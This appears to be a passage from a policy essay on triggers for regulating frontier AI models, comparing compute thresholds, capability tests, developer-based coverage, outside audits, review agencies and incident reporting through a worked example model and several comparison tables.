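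The proposal depends on accurate accounting. A company could rent chips that its logs don't cover, or describe capabilities work as safety research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, one that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is two-fifths over the cap.

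Amodei is open to limits on research compute but, Johnson reports, prefers to block the training or deployment of more capable models until safeguards improve. Blocking gives companies a reason to improve safety that a compute cap does not, because better safeguards let them continue sooner. But Lifland points out that the science of assessing risk is still too immature to avoid disputed judgements about when a model is safe enough. A company losing millions of dollars a day would press hard for a favourable judgement. A compute cap would leave less to argue about, because an auditor could check it by counting chip-hours.

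A slowdown across the industry can also favour whoever is ahead. If B is 20 days behind A and both slow to half speed, B needs 40 days to reach A's current level. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei may be sincere, but his company's lead is a good reason for a government to set the pace.

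### Developers outside the rule

A rule can put the companies it covers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, but how much depends on what the rule delays. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American model waits 30 days for review while work on the next one continues, each launch comes 30 days later than it otherwise would. The public lead therefore shrinks by one month in total, however many models are reviewed. Delays from limits on research add up, and a year's delay could eliminate the lead if Chinese companies kept their pace.

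Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and would pause research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. A 30-day review could fit either view, so the disagreement matters more for a cap that lasts for years.

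Governments can regulate some foreign developers by setting rules for models released in their markets. The EU Act applies to any company that places a covered model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so competitors in that market face the same duties. A developer can still launch later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after privacy regulators had raised questions.

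Open-weight models are harder to deal with. The US framework excludes them, so a closed model could spend 30 days in review while an open one with similar abilities was released immediately. Such a release could also trigger OpenAI's rival-release clause. Because the release would be permanent, any resulting case for weaker safeguards at OpenAI could last indefinitely.

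## Rules that combine several triggers

Each kind of trigger has different weaknesses, so many proposals use several in sequence. They usually start with something easy to measure before training, nearly always compute, to select the models worth examining. Capability evaluations then identify which of those models are dangerous. Dangerous models need safeguards before employees or customers use them, and incident reports can later trigger another evaluation of any model.

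### From filter to incident report

The compute trigger comes first because governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual version of this approach. Companies would begin by notifying the government of very large training runs. As models became more capable, a company would also have to argue in writing that a planned run was acceptably safe, and eventually it might need approval to start. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and a regulator could demand more safeguards or refuse release. Companies that stayed outside the scheme could lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

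The compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest using capability tests to adjust it. For example, if the least compute that had ever produced a given score was 10^25 operations, and a new model reached that score with 5 × 10^24, regulators could halve the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use such tests as the main trigger, because no test covers every unknown danger. But a broad set of tests is enough to show that training has become more efficient.

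Each step in a sequence of triggers can miss dangerous models. If the filter picks out 90% of dangerous models and the tests detect 80% of those, together they find 72%. A regulator could reduce these misses by adding a second way into the process, such as testing every large developer's best model regardless of compute or examining any model after a serious incident.

Test results also matter only if they have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's testing body, CAISI, must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. Requiring developers to wait until CAISI finished would solve that problem but let a slow or hostile agency delay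 a release indefinitely. A fixed deadline with one extension, which the agency must justify in writing, seems a reasonable compromise.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects more broadly that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is slightly too strong, since the European Commission can question whether a developer's measures are adequate, but it is a fair criticism of the American state laws.

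Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring them from developers and accepting them from users. The regulator defines the harms to report, such as injury or financial loss, and doesn't have to guess their causes. The California report advises starting with a short list of harms and extending it later, because overly broad definitions in other fields have buried useful reports among trivial ones. It also cites evidence that people often fail to report adverse vaccine reactions even when the law requires it, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

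Defining a reportable incident can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition. The EU code and California's law both vary their reporting deadlines by the severity of the incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this layered design. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could change by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding safeguards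 stalled that September, and that AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

### One model under every rule

Take a model that used 5.4 × 10^25 operations. It enters internal use on 15 March, passes a cyber threshold on 1 April, and is due to reach partners on 1 June and the public on 1 July. The dates in the table below depend on these assumptions:

- Pretraining runs from 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 and takes 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning adds 0.9 × 10^25 between March and May. The developer forecasts the total before it starts.
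- The version that employees get on 15 March is below the cyber threshold. Further training takes the model past it on 1 April.
- The developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but none of its models has used 10^26 operations.
- All the partners are in the United States, and the public release includes the EU.
- The developer reports honestly, and officials start their reviews on time.

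| Type of rule | When it first acts on this model | Days of internal use by then |
|---|---|---|
| Layered rule | Notice before 1 December; tests before 15 March and again on 1 April | 0 |
| Compute threshold of 10^25, as in the EU | Notice by 15 December; safety framework by 12 January; model report by 1 July | 0 |
| Compute threshold of 10^26, as in California and New York | Never | None |
| Developer spending above $1 billion, with quarterly reports | Developer already covered; the report of 30 June is the first to include the cyber result | 107 for the result |
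| Closeness to the best current models, with audits | About 1 March, when there is a model to score | 0 |
| Capability threshold, with tests after each round of training | 1 April | 17 |
| Capability threshold, with tests every 1 January and 1 July | 1 July | 108 |
| US order of June 2026 | 2 May at the earliest, if the developer takes part and the NSA's threshold covers the model | 48 |
| Mandatory 30-day review before release | 2 May if partner access counts as release, otherwise 1 June | 48 or 78 |
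| Release to any outside user | 1 June | 78 |
| General release | 1 July | 108 |
| Action after a complaint about a public product | 4 July, at the speed of the June 2026 directive | 111 |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Never without an incident; by 23 April after a breach on 20 April | 39 |

The European Commission would hear about this model more than three months before it became good at hacking, but at that point would know only that a large model was coming. A capability threshold is tied to the actual danger, but the date it triggers a response depends entirely on when someone runs the test. With two fixed test dates a year, the developer would find out that the model had crossed the threshold on the day of the public launch.

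The layered rule works here only because it requires a second test. A single test before internal use would have correctly cleared the model on 15 March, and employees could then have used a much more dangerous version for months. The result on 1 April leaves 61 days before partners get the model, enough for a 30-day review and a month of repairs. A review that starts on 2 May would end on the day partners get the model, so any serious finding would delay the release.

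As training becomes more efficient, a model as capable as one that meets the EU's compute threshold today could fall below it within about a year. Regulators would then need another way to identify which models to test for capability, such as developer size or closeness to the best models.

### Several thresholds, each for its own purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists four things a threshold can measure: the size of the developer, the cost of training, the model's test results and its effect on society. It advises choosing whichever matches the purpose of the duty. For instance, a headcount threshold can spare start-ups, a test of hacking skill suits a rule about misuse, and the number of commercial users suits a rule about dependence on one system. A law could use all of these and attach different duties to each.

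The report accepts compute as a first filter but not as the only threshold. It recommends that governments be able to update the threshold's value and to replace the measure itself if it stops working. This is good advice, but it leaves most of the hard choices, including the penalties and the appeals process, to whoever writes the law.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose making the company the main trigger. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose risks change daily with how they operate, and contrast them with drug companies, whose products stay the same after leaving the factory.

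A company's duties could then cover dangers that no single model creates. A developer might let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weak model that knows a lot about them.

This approach also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly or create a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. Under that rule, the developer in the example would probably have to report on 15 March instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

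Coverage does not depend on test results, so a developer can't escape regulation by not looking for danger. It could try to split its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

Their approach is weaker on dangerous models from smaller firms, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. At the rental price used earlier, the model in the example would cost about $76 million to train, less than a tenth of their illustrative threshold. *The California Report* also warns against general measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since spending on AI research is a much better measure of AI activity than head count. Ball and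 Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, similar to California's SB 53, that would impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold.

### A moving definition and outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold moves as the best systems improve, so a legislature doesn't have to keep revising a number.

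How much the definition covers depends on the pace of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index. If the best score had risen by 28.8 points in the past year, a model would need about 151 to count as frontier, and Mythos Preview, at about 161, would qualify. If the best score had risen by 15.7 points, a model would need about 164, and Mythos Preview would not qualify, though it would be just as good at hacking. The threshold therefore needs separate tests for particular dangers, which the paper suggests as a possible addition.

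Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and major training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

A company could correct factual errors in the draft report and respond to preliminary findings, and any remaining disputes would go to arbitration. The audit itself could not stop a launch. Pressure on the company would come from insurers, government buyers and investors, or from a law that required a good report before release. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

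### An agency with graduated powers

Rasser proposes a statutory agency, built on CAISI, that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. It would use outside evaluators to validate its work and would have to issue written findings. He gives no numerical threshold for which models count as frontier, so Congress or the agency would have to set one.

The agency could also respond to an urgent threat at any time. It would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against test results it already held for the model. It could then issue a temporary order, but it would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. The remedies would depend on the problem:

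| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access, conditions on use and more logging |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

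The government would bear the burden of proof, orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and developers could go to court. The time limits alone would not have shortened June's 18-day controls, because Rasser's agency could apparently keep a temporary order in place for up to 30 days. The choice of remedies would matter more, but officials and Anthropic would probably have disagreed about whether the problem belonged in the first row or the third. The agency would therefore also need published criteria for choosing between the rows.

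Rasser separates the power to evaluate a model from the power to restrict it. An evaluator without legal authority has to rely on ill-fitting laws such as export controls, while a government with that authority but no credible evaluator restricts models based on unchecked claims. He wants Congress to provide both powers.

### Who measures and how to appeal

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an AI equivalent of FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers under government supervision. The new body would write and enforce rules for all frontier developers, including rules for models that only employees use. The proposal offers the clearest appeal route. A developer could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court.

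| Proposal | Who measures | How the threshold changes | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Depends on the threshold; it favours measures that outsiders can check | Policymakers change the number or the measure itself | Left to the law that uses the threshold | Left to that law |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Mainly the developer's own accounts | Policymakers change the spending figure, probably seldom | Left open, from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants | Left open |
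| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Independent auditors | Moves with the best current models | Recommendations, or loss of certification | Corrections to the draft, then arbitration |
| Rasser | A government agency, with outside validation | Left to Congress or the agency | Four levels, from a repair to an emergency order | Court review |
| Thomas | Staff of the industry body | The supervising agency updates an initial 10^26 and later replaces it with a capability test | Extra tests or monitoring; fines or suspension by the supervisor | Board, supervisor, then federal court |

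Thomas gives the supervising agency control of the threshold because the threshold determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, and established companies would therefore want to set it to their own advantage.

### Cost, control and secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and the two highest levels of assurance several million dollars a year. A basic audit would add less than 1% to the cost of training the model in the example, but a start-up adapting a small model might find it too expensive and decide not to launch.

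Government reviews also need money. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser also cites an estimate that a well-equipped version would cost $84 million a year. With 24 notable launches a year, that budget would provide $3.5 million for each. But Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for employing a good AI engineer, so the whole budget would pay for only about 84 engineers.

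A regulator's source of funding affects who might capture it. Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient. Rasser would fund his agency through Congress to keep it independent of industry, while Thomas prefers a charge on companies that sell computing power. Thomas's plan protects the budget from political cuts and reduces any one developer's influence. But some of the largest sellers, such as Google and Amazon, also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do.

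Rasser and Thomas also differ on how to resist political pressure. Rasser relies partly on fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders. Thomas argues that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, which would make that protection weak. If he is right, Rasser's plan would have to rely mainly on written findings and court review. Thomas would instead put a private board between the government and the developers, with more independent members than industry members.

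Third Way considers letting CAISI decide directly which models are safe to release, and describes this option as straightforward but with drawbacks. Although it would make classified information easier to use, it would concentrate power in an agency under political control.

A deeper review exposes more secrets, which might include a company's training methods, ways around its safeguards, or questions about biological weapons that are dangerous to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises or monitored devices, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. These precautions are sensible, but an auditor who works for several companies could still carry ideas between them.

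Reviews can also delay launches. Rasser expects most of his 30-day review period to overlap with tests that companies already run. That is plausible for a first review but less plausible if the agency finds a problem near the end.

Open-weight models don't fit a system that relies on one company to control access. Thomas would let American businesses offer an open-weight model only if it met domestic safety rules. The supervising agency could keep a register of cleared models and test them at public expense, which would spare small firms from repeating the tests. Businesses would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. These rules would do little to stop someone from downloading a dangerous model and running it privately.

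### Acting on a danger that no rule names

No list of capability thresholds will be complete, so a regulator needs some discretion. If a model turned out to be able to disable hospital equipment, officials should not have to wait months for a new rule. But officials who can act on any serious danger could also use that power to punish a company they dislike.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach. A broad definition of harm is useful for unexpected dangers, but it needs strict limits when the remedy is this severe.

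One limit is to define the harm in law, for example by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, without naming a product or method. Officials would then have to explain in writing how the evidence met that definition. They should also run the same test on comparable models. If a rival's model did equally well, they would have to restrict both models or justify treating them differently.

Officials should use the mildest remedy that deals with the danger. An official who can require a repair, limit access or turn off one feature has less reason to shut down a whole product. In an emergency, officials might have to issue the order before making these checks, but the checks should come within days, and an outside evaluator should confirm the result.

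Temporary orders should also expire unless officials turn their reasoning into a standard for every developer. Suppose an agency restricts one model for 30 days because the model can attack a previously overlooked kind of equipment. To extend the restriction, the agency would have to say publicly which ability concerns it and which safeguards it will accept, while keeping the attack secret. Other developers could then test their own models, and the first company would know what it had to fix. A court could review the standard even after the original model was back on sale. That would avoid what happened in June, when the lawsuit against the export controls ended before a judge could rule.
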